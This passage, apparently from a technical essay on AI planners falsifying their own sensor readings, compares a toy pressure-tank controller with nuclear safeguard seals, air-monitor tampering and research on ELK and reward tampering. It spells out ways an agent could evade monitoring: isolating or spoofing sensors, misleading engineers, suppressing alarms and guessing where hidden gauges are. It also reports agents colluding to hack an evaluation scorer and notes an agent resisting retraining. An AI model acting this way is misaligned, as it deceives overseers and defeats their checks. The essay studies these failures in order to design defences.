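Similarly, a planner operates the valves and perhaps the network around its own sensors as part of its job, and its world model may include the seals and the inspection schedule. But a host state can hire experts in electronics and covert entry to work on a seal by hand, whereas a planner that controls only two valves and a network connection needs a robot or a person to break or replace one. It might get a technician to do this by filing a maintenance request. The technician would open the seal with permission and fit a new one, and nothing in the records would look unusual. The comparison fits best for planners with wide access to people and machines.

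### Seals and signed data in practice

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses both methods on a large scale. Its inspectors close containers and hatches with coin-sized seals and may return years later to check whether anyone has opened them. According to the IAEA's *Small Device, Big Effect*, inspectors verified more than 17,000 of these seals in 2021. An older IAEA overview lists more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. The agency's newer cameras sit in tamper-indicating housings, and it receives some of the data in real time.

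Inspectors cannot verify the traditional metal seal on site. They have to cut it off and send it to headquarters, where examining the seals keeps about two staff busy and is "relatively subjective", a specialist told Nuclear Engineering International. The agency is gradually replacing the metal seal with one whose parts are etched with unique patterns that inspectors can check in the field.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) also describes a new electronic seal, already in use at eight facilities in four states. In some storage areas, the agency uses a laser curtain to detect intrusions instead of sealing each container. By the end of 2024, it had these curtains at five facilities in four states.

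### How easily seals fail

Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years testing whether seals reveal interference. In *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, Johnston, Garcia and Grace (1995) report defeating all 79 seals they examined. An attack counted as a defeat only if it gave access to whatever the seal protected and left no evidence that the usual inspection would detect. The team later extended the study to 94 seals.

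Johnston and Garcia describe 132 successful attacks in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, with at least one for each of 94 seals. The attacks used only simple tools and materials that one person could carry.

| | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one practised person | 4.3 minutes | 3 seconds | 125 minutes |
| Cost of one attack | $56 | $0.15 | $750 |

More expensive seals were hardly better, since each extra dollar in price added, on average, less than a second to the time needed to defeat a seal. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) later reported 289 attacks on 198 seals, and the team defeated all the seals quickly. By 2008 the total was 393 attacks on 244 seals, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*. More than half of those seals were used for critical purposes,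 and about 19% had a role in nuclear safeguards.

These figures overstate how easily a real intruder would succeed. The times are for someone who has already practised the attack, and they exclude the work of inventing it. The team also had an alternative design to promote. It judged that 60% of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, mostly changes in how people install and inspect the seals, but Johnston and colleagues found in 2002 that users almost never made such changes. The studies also predate the IAEA's newest seals, so they don't show how well those would perform.

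The price of the tank's seal is a poor guide to how much the seal adds to the effort c. A seal that a skilled person can defeat in four minutes adds little if the planner can enlist such a person, but much more if the planner has no way to act on the seal.

Weak enclosures also undermine signatures, since anyone who breaks in and extracts the private key can sign false readings. Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007), in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering*, conclude that seals and standard encryption together do not provide enough security for nuclear monitoring data. They propose a different cipher, but a cipher cannot correct misleading data when an agent has manipulated the scene and the sensor records it accurately.

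The team's alternative to conventional seals is the "anti-evidence" seal. A conventional seal has to store evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, and in the meantime the intruder can hide or erase that evidence or fit a fresh counterfeit. An anti-evidence seal starts with a secret that indicates nobody has tampered with it, and erases the secret as soon as it detects interference. The intruder then has no evidence to remove, and cannot restore the secret without knowing it. Sandia's monitor follows a similar principle when it destroys its keys and falls back on a default key, which the inspectors can recognise.

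### A secret inside the guarded object

All these seals protect an instrument or a container. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, discussed a proposal to protect the guarded object itself. In the example, a camera guards a diamond in a vault, and an AI system might falsify the video. A commenter suggested hiding a small, light-powered security tag containing a cryptographic secret in the diamond. A laser would constantly query the tag, and the camera would record the responses. The tag would prove that it holds the secret without revealing it, using a procedure called a zero-knowledge proof.

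To replace the video with a false one, the system would have to extract the secret, or redirect the signals to and from the tag, between two camera frames, which are a thousandth of a second apart at 1,000 frames a second. The commenter thought this could be made extremely hard, though not physically impossible, and was unsure whether the idea would work for anything much more complicated than a diamond in a vault.

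Christiano found it quite plausible that cryptography, together with hardware that destroys its secrets when it detects trouble, could protect sensors even against attackers far more capable than people. He thought it would help greatly against a system that intercepts signals on their way to a data centre. But he identified the tagging step as the weak point. The proof shows that the tag responded, which is evidence about the diamond only while the tag is inside it. The hardware therefore has to destroy the secret if someone removes the tag, which again requires a sensor to detect the removal. He also doubted that safety would ever ultimately depend on hardening sensors, and said he would much prefer a solution that did not.

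The weak point is worse for the tank because a pressure, unlike a diamond, can't hold a tag. Designers could instead put the tag in the isolation valve, with a switch that erases the tag's secret when the valve turns. A correct answer from the tag would then show that the switch had detected no movement. Designers would still have to rely on physics to infer the tank's pressure from the valve's position.

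### From evidence to consequences

Suppose the designers do put a seal on the isolation valve. It can deter the planner only if someone examines it, recognises the damage and imposes a penalty that counts in the planner's cost. Suppose closing the valve leaves a visible trace 95% of the time, an inspector examines the seal after one batch in five and recognises the damage 80% of the time, and the operators then impose the penalty of 10 in three quarters of cases. The chance of a penalty is

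0.95 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.114,

so the expected penalty is 1.14. With an effort of 0.5, the planner expects to pay 1.64 for a gain of 2, and tampering is worthwhile. A perfect seal would raise the total only to 1.70. Inspecting two batches in five with the original seal would raise it to 2.78 and deter the planner. In this example, money spent on a better seal would be wasted, while money spent on inspections would not.

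This calculation assumes that the planner counts a later penalty. An inspection the next morning falls outside the tank's planning window, and the total cost in LeCun's design covers only that window. Unless the designers add a cost for penalties expected after the window, the planner compares a gain of 2 with an effort of 0.5 and ignores the seal.

States have similar difficulties with consequences. SIPRI, a peace research institute, says one purpose of verification is to deter violations through a credible threat of discovery. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, argues that deterrence also requires a sufficient penalty, and that there is no consensus on how to handle states that may have broken their agreements. Inspectors may also be unable to reach the evidence. In March 2026 the IAEA (2026) told its board that Iran had let inspectors into facilities unaffected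 by the attacks of June 2025, but had not otherwise provided the reports or access its safeguards agreement required.

### Harm before the inspection

Evidence of tampering can also arrive too late to prevent harm. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *New Approaches to Tamper and Intrusion Detection for Safeguards and Transport Security* distinguishes tamper detection, which happens after the fact, from intrusion detection, which happens in real time. A passive seal provides only tamper detection.

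How quickly someone has to respond depends on whether the aim is to deter the planner or to protect the tank. At 9 bar the tank drains 0.075 cubic metres a minute faster than at 4, so the planner gains 0.075 a minute. If an alarm always forces the planner back to the honest plan within 6 minutes and 40 seconds, the gain never exceeds the effort of 0.5, and the planner leaves the valve alone even without a penalty. But a tank built for 4 bar might burst in the first minute at 9. An alarm after five minutes would deter a planner that predicted it correctly, but if the planner didn't, the tank might already have burst.

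The IAEA adjusts its inspections to how long a violation would take. It classes a state's possible route to weapons material as near term if it would take two years or less, and generally checks shorter routes more often. Inspections every few months can be useful on that timescale, but only an automatic response is fast enough for the tank, such as a tamper switch that closes the nitrogen valve.

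### When the alarm passes through the planner's software

An alarm is useless if the planner can suppress it. Suppose the seal on the isolation valve has an electronic switch, and the plant's control system records "seal broken" when the switch opens. If the planner can write to that system, it can delete the record or block the message. Tampering is then as unlikely to be detected as it would be without a seal.

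The principle behind anti-evidence seals suggests a better arrangement. With every reading, the seal sends a signed message that it is intact, which includes the latest random number. The seal loses its signing key when it breaks. A separate computer closes the nitrogen valve whenever a valid message fails to arrive. The messages can safely pass through the planner's software, because deleting or altering one would close the valve. To keep the valve open after breaking the seal, the planner would need a new valid message, which the seal could no longer sign. The separate computer also needs its own connection to the valve, or the planner could cancel the closing command.

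The IAEA may face a version of this problem at Sweden's planned repository for spent nuclear fuel, where seals will go on and come off transport containers almost daily for decades. Sending inspectors each time would be too burdensome, so *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), from Sandia, considers seals that the state's own operators would apply, check and remove. The inspectors would then depend on evidence that the inspected party had handled at every stage.

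The IAEA reports that it has authorised deep-learning analysis of surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada, which greatly reduces the time inspectors spend on reviews. In a plant where a planner could influence such software, the designers would have to protect it as carefully as the seal.

### False alarms

A plant that stops whenever a message is missing will also stop for every dead battery and broken cable. The IAEA reports that its electronic seals and other monitoring systems in the field have an availability above 99.9%, which it defines as fewer than one failure in 1,000 uses, and it credits redundancy and regular maintenance. At one failure in 1,000 uses, a plant that ran 20 batches a day and used one such seal for each batch would still have a failure about every 50 days.

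Inspectors who see many false alarms may also dismiss real ones, as operators might with the voting gauges. If inspectors examine 17,000 seals in a year and wrongly suspect one in every 1,000, a single real case of tampering would be mixed in with 17 false alarms.

When a device erases its keys in response to suspected tampering, a false alarm also disables the sensor until someone replaces it or loads new keys. If vibration triggers this once every two years in each of three signing transmitters, the plant loses one about every eight months. A planner might also learn that opening the nitrogen valve abruptly shakes a transmitter enough to erase its key. If the voting system then dropped that transmitter and continued with the others, the planner could use the tamper response to remove an accurate sensor. Stopping the plant after every erased key prevents this, but each false alarm then reduces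 output.

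## Sensors outside the agent's reach

A planner can influence a transmitter without opening its housing if it can shake the transmitter hard enough to erase its key. Seals and signatures reduce the number of ways a planner can affect a reading without being noticed. The third defense is meant to remove them all by putting a sensor where nothing the planner does can make its reading false.

### What "out of reach" means

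Every useful pressure sensor responds to the planner's actions, because opening the nitrogen valve raises the pressure and the reading should rise with it. The planner must therefore have no way to influence the reading except by changing the pressure in the tank. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, no chain of causes may lead from any action to Θ, the conditions that determine how the reading depends on the pressure. Such chains can be long, and designers may miss one.

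Suppose the designers install a flow meter two kilometres down the outlet pipe, on a customer's site. Liquid barely compresses, so the flow at the meter equals the flow out of the tank. A separate computer converts the flow into a pressure, which is used in the safety cost. A flow of 0.15 cubic metres a minute corresponds to 4 bar, and 0.225 to 9 bar. The meter has its own power supply and cable, and the planner controls neither.

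The planner's actuators may still affect the meter through the pipe, because slamming the outlet valve shut sends a pressure wave down the pipe that could damage the meter. The planner could also tamper with the computer if it takes software updates from a network the planner can access. Signing the readings would protect them only until the signature is checked.

The planner can also act through people. Engineers have to change the conversion when the plant switches to a thinner liquid. If the planner can send them a false notice of a switch, they will make the computer convert a flow of 0.225 into 4 bar, believing they are correcting the conversion. A planner that can write programs or send requests to other automated systems can also affect whatever those systems can affect. For example, the customer's scheduling software might be able to switch the meter to a maintenance mode.

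Even with all these routes closed, the planner may be able to change the scene. Suppose the outlet pipe has a branch near the tank that leads to a spare vessel, and the planner operates the branch's valve. At 9 bar, the tank loses 0.225 cubic metres of liquid a minute, and the planner sends a third of it down the branch. The meter correctly measures the remaining 0.15 cubic metres a minute, so the computer reports 4 bar. Since the task cost counts only the liquid left in the tank, G is 2, as it was with the isolation valve.

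The planner could also cause a false reading by partly closing the outlet valve, so that only 0.15 cubic metres a minute leave the tank at 9 bar. But the tank would then drain no faster than it would at 4 bar, so G is zero. At least as far as the incentive is concerned, designers can therefore ignore some routes to a false reading and concentrate on those that let the planner keep the benefit of breaking the limit.

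### Water sprayed beside air monitors

Officials in China interfered with air-quality stations even after the central government had tried to put the instruments beyond their reach. They had a motive because poor air could count against them in performance assessments. In Xi'an, four government employees tampered with monitoring equipment 28 times in February and early March 2016, according to Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018). SowetanLIVE's *China punishes officials for tampering with smog monitoring* (2018) reports that methods there included stuffing sensors with cotton and removing surveillance tapes.

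The environment ministry responded by taking the stations away from the local authorities it was monitoring. Radio Free Asia (2016) reported that the ministry was moving 1,436 stations from provincial, city and county bureaus to private operators. By January 2018, SowetanLIVE reported, it was bringing all of them under central control and denying local authorities access to the equipment.

Some local officials then changed the air around the stations instead. In late November 2017, the city government of Shaoyang sent two trucks to spray water vapour near two stations during smog, according to Caixin (2018). A few days later, officials in Shizuishan used a mist cannon for four days around a national station on the roof of the city's environmental protection bureau. *Frozen water offers evidence of deception* (Zheng, 2018) describes how the water ran down the building and froze, and the ice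 was evidence of the spraying. *Air quality data faked; officials punished* (Hou, 2018) reports that a ministry spokesman later counted nine stations in seven cities where officials had manipulated data with water that December and January.

In Changde, according to Hou, seven people entered a station and two of them sprayed the equipment, so the ban on access had not worked everywhere. The trucks in Shaoyang are the clearer example of changing only the scene. Droplets from a mist cannon are thought to absorb particles and carry them to the ground, and CGTN's *'Iced' building reveals bid to fabricate air quality data* cites engineers' estimates that this lowers coarse particles by 20% and fine ones by 5%. An instrument nearby would correctly measure slightly cleaner air, but the rest of the city would be breathing the same smog as before.

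The purpose of spraying water near an air-quality monitor can be hard to prove, because spraying is also an ordinary way to control dust. In 2025, opponents of the Delhi government accused it of spraying water around monitoring stations to lower the readings. The Star's *India's capital accused of tampering with air quality readings* (2025) reports that critics also alleged that the government had switched stations off at key times. Business Today's *Delhi Pollution Row* (2025) reports that the governing party replied that the sprinkling was legitimate dust control.

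The Chinese ministry avoided this question by objecting to the act itself. Its 2018 notice held that spraying a sampling point disrupts monitoring even if the officials admit no motive and the readings don't visibly change. China's State Council now takes a similar approach in its regulation on environmental monitoring, *生态环境监测条例* (2025), in force since January 2026. The regulation forbids companies that monitor their own emissions to interfere with the sampling environment, and lists this separately from altering the equipment. It also forbids anyone to disrupt an official air-quality station, with a fine of 20,000 to 200,000 yuan. The equivalent for the tank would be a rule that the branch valve stays shut during draining, whatever the planner's reason for opening it.

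Falsifying monitoring data had been a crime for about a year when the spraying came to light. The law professor Wang Canfa told Zheng that the number of cases showed the punishments were not an effective deterrent. A planner that controls a few valves has far fewer options than a city government with trucks and staff, but the officials needed no special skill, only something they could operate near the air inlet.

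### Sensors the agent does not know about

If designers cannot be sure that a sensor is beyond reach, they might hide it. Paul Christiano examined this idea in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about the world when the sensors show something else. In the example of the diamond in the vault, operators train a model to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They hope it will learn to report what it knows, but it may instead learn to predict what a person would conclude from the sensors. Christiano calls such a model a human simulator, and it gives the wrong answer whenever the sensors would fool a person.

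The proposal is to install a second, held-out set of sensors and never ask the model to predict their readings. People look at the extra readings before they answer the training questions, and so may notice tampering that the original cameras missed. Christiano's counterexample is a better human simulator, which predicts the readings of all the sensors and then works out what a person would conclude from them. This may take little more computation than before. The system could discover the extra sensors directly or guess their positions from the operators' past behaviour. It doesn't have to know exactly which ones exist, because when in doubt it can predict what a sensor would show and assume that somebody will look at it.

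Operators can make it harder for an agent to guess where the sensors are, for example by installing them after training and keeping the purchase records out of the data. But a system with general engineering knowledge would still know where engineers tend to put gauges.

A hidden gauge on the tank also cannot replace the pressure transmitter. The planner has to predict a gauge's reading to score plans by it, so the gauge that supplies the safety cost cannot be secret. A hidden gauge can only expose tampering afterwards or trigger a shutdown, so it raises the chance of detection, d, but leaves G unchanged. If the planner learns where the gauge is and how to falsify it, the gauge no longer deters tampering.

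Randomness can help where secrecy is hard to maintain. If the hidden gauge is active in one batch out of five, chosen at random, and always exposes tampering when active, the planner faces a 20% risk of exposure in every batch. That is above the earlier threshold of 12.5%, so the planner doesn't tamper. If it can predict when the gauge will be active, it can tamper safely in the other four batches. Pollution monitoring in the United States may have this weakness. Reilly (2025), in *Watchdog warns industry could foil air pollution monitors*, reports that the Environmental Protection Agency had posted the schedule of its intermittent monitors online. The agency's internal watchdog warned that companies could learn when monitoring would happen and adjust their emissions.

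### Sensors that nobody has built

An agent might find any sensor that exists, even a hidden one. Christiano also considers a proposal that uses predicted readings from sensors that don't exist. Operators choose sensors at random, install them, and train a model he calls Predict+ to predict a sensor's reading from its description. They can then use the model to predict the readings of many other sensors that they never installed, and look for signs of tampering in the predictions.

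The weakness is that the training data only describes sensors that somebody built, so the model is never trained on questions about sensors that don't exist. If it can tell which sensors exist, it might treat the description of a nonexistent one as a sign that something odd has happened to the dataset, and predict whatever data would follow from that. Such a model would make no mistakes in training, but its answers about nonexistent sensors would be useless for detecting tampering.

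Predict+ could also give a correct answer that doesn't help. Suppose the planner closes the isolation valve of every pressure gauge it finds on the tank, and an engineer asks what a fourth gauge would have read. The planner would have found that gauge and closed its valve too, so the correct answer is 2 bar. Christiano gives a more extreme case in which tiny machines take apart the objects in a room and replace them with identical-looking copies. If someone breaks an egg to check, the machines imitate the sound and produce a yolk. No sensor that people could add would reveal the difference.

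### Checking after the fact

Operators could instead wait until the system has acted and then investigate. In Christiano's version, a second AI designs an experiment to show that the original sensors are wrong, for example by guiding people through building an X-ray machine that reveals an empty vault. The proposal fails if no experiment can reveal the truth, which could happen if the system has also corrupted the instruments that record the result or the equipment people use to run the experiment.

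The tank has a simpler version of the problem, because pressure leaves few traces once it has changed. By the time an engineer arrives with a portable gauge, the planner may have brought the pressure back down to 4 bar, and the gauge will correctly read 4. A gauge with a second pointer that stays at the highest pressure reached would preserve the evidence, but the designers would have to install it beforehand, where the planner might be able to isolate it.

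An AI assigned to reveal tampering could propose an experiment that itself tampers with the sensors, which would look alarming even if nothing had been wrong. Operators might therefore count only short experiments as evidence, on the assumption that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than tampering anew.

Christiano uses a made-up formula to show how this could go wrong. Suppose tampering for 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to undo. After 200 steps of tampering, exposing the result takes only 10 steps. After 3,100, it takes 300, which is longer than a fresh 200-step attempt at tampering. The thoroughly falsified vault would then look less suspicious than an honest one on the operators' test.

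Another proposal is to look for plans that resemble failed tampering, much as Roger and colleagues trained a probe on inconsistent measurements. A plan that puts a convincing false picture on a camera might differ only slightly from one that puts an absurd picture there, and people would recognise the absurd one. Christiano answers that some tampering plans may not resemble any plan that fails visibly. In his extreme example, a system fixes its next 50,000 actions in advance and installs a device that cuts the power to its motors if it deviates from them. Changing one action then results in no tampering at all, rather than a failed attempt that people could recognise.

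Christiano claims only that these failures are possible. He does not estimate how likely they are, and he accepts that the proposals may work in practice. His method puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a defense, so a single conceivable failure counts against it, even one that involves tiny machines. An engineer with a real tank could reasonably dismiss the machines, but a planner that guesses where a gauge is, or restores the pressure before anyone checks, needs no unknown technology and deserves more attention.

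### Shared and separate sensors

One way to protect an experiment is to run it with the same sensors and actuators that the agent uses for its own work, so that the agent would disable itself if it disabled them. Everitt and colleagues describe this restraint, and it applies only as long as the agent needs the readings it would corrupt.

This creates a trade-off for designers who want a separate safety sensor, because separating the sensors also removes a reason not to tamper. Suppose the liquid in the tank foams when the pressure changes quickly, and the planner uses the pressure transmitter to keep the pressure steady. If it closes the isolation valve, it can no longer detect the changes, so foam forms and slows the outlet, leaving an extra 1.6 cubic metres in the tank. The cost of the tampering plan rises from 3 to 4.6, so G is only 0.4, less than the effort of 0.5.

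Suppose the designers add a second transmitter that supplies only the safety cost, and place it where tampering takes three times the effort. The planner can falsify the new one and still use the original to control the foam.

| Sensor that supplies the safety cost | G | Effort | Does undetected tampering pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one the planner also uses for control | 0.4 | 0.5 | No |
| A separate one, equally easy to falsify | 2 | 0.5 | Yes |
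| A separate one, harder to falsify | 2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| A separate one, beyond the planner's reach | 0 | not possible | No |

A separate sensor that is difficult but not impossible to reach can therefore be worse than a shared one. Separation helps the designers only if it makes tampering impossible or raises the effort and risk of tampering by more than it raises G.

Sharing a sensor is otherwise a weak protection, because it discourages only tampering that destroys information. If the planner makes the transmitter subtract 5 bar from every reading, the safety cost is calculated from a reading of 4 bar when the tank is at 9. The planner, which made the change, can add the 5 back, so it can still track every fluctuation and control the foam. Christiano makes a similar point about a video that looks harmless to people but carries useful information in details they would not notice. He adds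 that a system may stop depending on its original sensors once it has built tools or copies of itself, and that it may sometimes have reason to tamper even if doing so somewhat hinders its own work.

### A failure of isolation in 2026

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a July incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents designed to work in isolation had been communicating, and some 700 joined the attack, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. SC Media's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports the investigators' conclusion that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how their test's scorer worked.

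The scorer turned observations of the agents' work into a score, which is roughly the role the safety cost has for the tank. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them so they can replace it. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she called concentrating only on securing the test environments a "losing battle" because more capable agents with the same motivations would keep looking for gaps.

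The conclusion about motive is less certain than the break-in itself. The investigators had six days to examine more than 70,000 messages and files, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them, including one that had taken part in the hack. Cotra told Axios that they did not believe this agent had deceived them but could not confirm it. The agents that broke in were language models working on computer security problems, with far wider access to software than a controller with a few valves would have. Still, the incident is direct evidence that designers should not assume agents are isolated just because they intended them to be. A designer who checked each agent's reach separately would also have missed what many of them could do together.

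### What one unreachable sensor would settle

Suppose the designers weld a pressure gauge into the wall of the tank, with no pipe or isolation valve, and wire it to a separate computer that calculates the safety cost. If the planner cannot make this gauge read falsely or change its reading before the cost is calculated, every plan that takes the tank to 9 bar has a high predicted safety cost. The planner then gains nothing by falsifying the other pressure gauges, so G is zero for them without any penalty or inspection.

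The system must still give the welded gauge enough weight. If it uses the median reading, a planner can override the welded gauge by isolating two ordinary ones. The system should instead use the highest reading or, as with the safe states in Theorem 19, rely only on the gauge known to be safe. If it uses the highest reading, the ordinary gauges still offer some protection when the welded gauge fails by accident.

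The welded gauge also protects only the reading it supplies. If the planner can make the level gauge show an empty tank, it can cut its task cost from 5 to zero without draining any liquid, so G is 5. That would not burst the tank, but it would again give the planner a reason to corrupt its sensors. Each reading that enters the total cost needs its own argument that the planner cannot gain by falsifying it.

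Tests can reveal a route from the planner to the sensor, but they cannot by themselves show that no route exists. If the planner controls ten devices with three settings each, there are 59,049 combinations, and trying each for one minute would take 41 days. Even that would miss plans that depend on the order of the steps or on the state of the tank, such as freezing damp gas in a pipe.

Designers can do better by building the sensor with fewer routes for tampering. The welded gauge has no pipe for the planner to block, so nobody has to list the ways of blocking one. But its housing still has a temperature, its computer still needs power, and somebody has to calibrate it. The designers have to show that the planner cannot use any of these to produce a false reading, and they have to show it again whenever the planner's access changes.

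## Objectives that do not reward false readings

Designers can change the planner's objective instead of keeping the planner away from a sensor. A false reading lowers the planner's cost only if the cost depends on that reading, so a different objective can bring G to zero or below without any barrier.

### Three planners at the tank

Suppose a plan receives a safety penalty of 10 for every bar by which its highest pressure exceeds 4, so running at 9 bar has a penalty of 50. The best honest plan still has a penalty of 5. Three planners operate the same valves with the same world model and differ only in what they score. Each considers closing the isolation valve at 2 bar and then running the tank at 9.

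The first planner scores predicted readings. It predicts that the transmitter will show 2 bar, so the plan costs 3 and G is 2, as before.

The second scores the whole history of its actions and readings. Its designers wrote a rule that counts any reading taken with the isolation valve closed as 9 bar. This plan's history includes the command to close the valve, so the plan receives a penalty of 53.

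The third scores its *belief*, its estimate of the actual pressure given everything it has done and observed. While planning, it predicts what that estimate will be at each later step. After this plan, the estimate would take into account that one valve had been closed and the other opened wide, and that the level was falling too fast for 2 bar. The predicted estimate is therefore 9 bar, and the plan gets a penalty of 53.

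The third planner could also close the isolation valve and keep the pressure low, but it would then have less information. If its estimate were off by half a bar, high or low, it would have to aim for 3.5 bar to be sure of staying within the limit, which would leave about 5.26 cubic metres in the tank instead of 5. That is its best tampering plan, so G is −0.26.

The second and third planners behave differently when they find a trick the designers did not foresee, such as a burst of cold nitrogen that freezes damp gas in the transmitter's pipe.

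| What the planner scores | Close the valve, run at 9 bar | Freeze the pipe, run at 9 bar | Best tampering plan | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted readings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| History, with a rule about the isolation valve | 53 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Belief about the pressure | 53 | 53 | 5.26 | −0.26 |

The last row assumes that the world model represents the pressure separately from the reading. If the model had learned from records only that the reading stays at 2 bar after a cold burst, and not that ice causes this, the third planner would believe the pressure was 2 bar. The frozen pipe would then give that planner the same gain of 2 as the other planners.

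### Scoring the whole history

Everitt and colleagues make four claims about false observations in their 2021 paper on reward tampering. Claim 6 is that a standard reinforcement learning agent, which resembles the first planner, may have an instrumental goal of falsifying the observations that determine its reward.

According to Claim 7, a history-based reward function can avoid the problem if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task. A deterministic policy prescribes one action for each possible history, so designers can check from the history whether the agent has followed the policy, and reward the agent only as long as it does so. In the paper's grid of rocks and diamonds, such a function would reward only an agent that takes one step up, steps to the right and stops, so an agent would get no reward for fake diamonds.

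As Everitt and colleagues note, a designer who already knew the right policy could program it directly. A useful reward function would have to recognise a safely drained tank while leaving the planner free to find a good way to drain it. The history contains enough information for this, since a belief summarises the history and cannot contain more information than the history does, but the rule is difficult to write. The second planner's designers had thought of the isolation valve but not of ice, much as Osei's penalties worked only for exploits the designer had listed.

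### Hibbard's proposal

In 2012, Hibbard proposed to address the delusion box by basing utility on the agent's model of the world. The agent first infers this model from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the model's states. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which he can neither see nor hear but is confident are resting in the kitchen. He cares about their state as his mental model represents it, so a false view of the kitchen would not serve his purpose.

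Let h be the history, q the learned model and z a possible history of the model's internal states. The utility of h is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z),

where the sum runs over every z. The agent works out the utility of each possibility and weights it by its probability. If the third planner gave a 70% probability to 9 bar and 30% to 4, its safety cost would be 0.7 × 50, or 35.

The formula averages utilities rather than states, which removes an incentive for the planner to block its own sensor. Suppose a worn regulator takes the tank to either 2 or 6 bar with equal probability, and the planner cannot correct the pressure afterwards. With the transmitter working, the planner expects to learn which pressure it is, and its expected safety penalty is half of 20, or 10. If it closes the isolation valve first, its best single estimate stays at 4 bar. A guardrail that scored this estimate would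 give no penalty, so the planner would gain 10 by closing the valve. Averaging the penalties gives 10 whether or not the valve is closed, so this gain disappears.

Hibbard demonstrates his proposal on a small simulated world with three hidden true-or-false variables. The agent observes two of them and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. The variables usually follow a fixed sequence, but at each step there is a 1% chance that the sequence breaks. The agent can replace its observations with any values, but it leaves them alone. Replacing them cannot improve its score, which depends on a variable in its model and not on what it observes. It also makes later guesses worse, because after 50 steps without true observations, the chance that the sequence has continued unbroken is only about 61%.

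Hibbard acknowledges that he argues from two examples and does not prove the result for a broad class of agents. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything, so false observations would neither help nor harm it. The designers also have to describe what they care about before the agent learns its model, and the description has to match something in the learned model. If nothing there corresponds to "the pressure in the tank", the agent fails or has to keep searching for a match.

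### The conditions in Claims 8 and 9

Everitt and colleagues examine a side effect of scoring beliefs in Claims 8 and 9. A learned system's belief is a set of numbers whose meaning depends on the model that produced it. One model might represent 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). If engineers replaced the first model with the second, an unchanged reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour.

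Claim 8 is that an agent that takes such changes into account may have an instrumental goal to preserve its present model. At the tank, the planner might have a reason to prevent engineers from retraining its world model, even if they wanted to correct a mistake. Claim 9 is that an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its model if it evaluates all future steps with its present model and assumes that its later actions will follow from that model too. LeCun's planner comes close to this design, because in each cycle it chooses a whole sequence of actions with its current world model.

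Claim 9 is about the model, not the sensors. The agent's actions can still affect the reward through Θ, the conditions that shape its observations, but the effect now passes through the belief. Everitt and colleagues conclude that scoring beliefs solves the problem of false observations only under further conditions. The first two conditions below are part of Claims 8 and 9, and the other two come from the paper's discussion of what else a solution needs.

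| Condition | Meaning at the tank | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The predictive model is private | The planner's beliefs affect the tank only through its actions | Operators see the estimates on a screen and open valves in response |
| The reward function is fixed | The safety cost stays the same | Somebody changes the program that computes it |
| The reward function can interpret the beliefs | The safety cost can tell a belief in 9 bar from a belief in 4 | Retraining changes what the numbers represent |
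| Observations sometimes reveal progress | Some later reading would differ between 4 and 9 bar | Every related instrument is permanently false |

The last condition matters because training a model to predict observations does not lead it to represent anything that observations never reveal. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent sees correctly at first and can later clear the fake diamonds from its view, so the real positions remain useful for prediction. If every instrument on the tank permanently read as if the tank were at 4 bar, a model that represented the pressure as 4 bar would predict all the readings perfectly. Occasional visits by a technician with a portable gauge could make the true pressure useful for prediction, provided that the planner could not restore the pressure before each visit.

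Designers can also use the reward to encourage informative observations. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent only when the history clearly shows that the task is complete. For the tank, the equivalent would be a safety penalty on any remaining probability of exceeding 4 bar. The planner would then benefit from keeping the isolation valve open. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues present these designs as principles and leave developing and testing practical algorithms to later work.

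### Seeking the true reward with poor data

An agent with no reason to falsify its observations can still receive false ones. Theorem 16 in the 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues shows how bad the results can be. It compares two agents in their model of corrupted rewards. Both start with a prior belief about the environment and update it as they learn, but one maximises observed reward, while the other maximises expected true reward and treats observed rewards only as evidence.

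The theorem makes the task easy in several ways. The agent can reach every state and stay in any state it likes, high rewards are common, and only a limited number of states, at least two, may be corrupt. Even so, there are sets of possible environments in which both agents have a worst-case regret per step of

1 − 1/n

in the long run, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. This is close to the worst possible result.

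Five states with observed rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 are enough to illustrate the proof. The agent that seeks true reward visits all of them and settles in the one it considers best, say the one with an observed reward of 1. A second environment has the same observed rewards, but that state's true reward is 0.2, and the state with an observed reward of 0.2 has a true reward of 1. Only these two states are corrupt. The agent cannot distinguish the environments, so it makes the same choice in both. In the second, it earns 0.2 per step instead of a possible 1, so its regret is 0.8, or 1 − 1/5.

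The agent's goal does not cause this failure, because the agent would leave the corrupt state at once if anything showed that the state was corrupt. The result describes the worst environment the agent might face, so it does not mean that such agents usually fail. It also requires a prior under which one state looks strictly better than the rest after the agent has seen them all, and some very even priors do not qualify.

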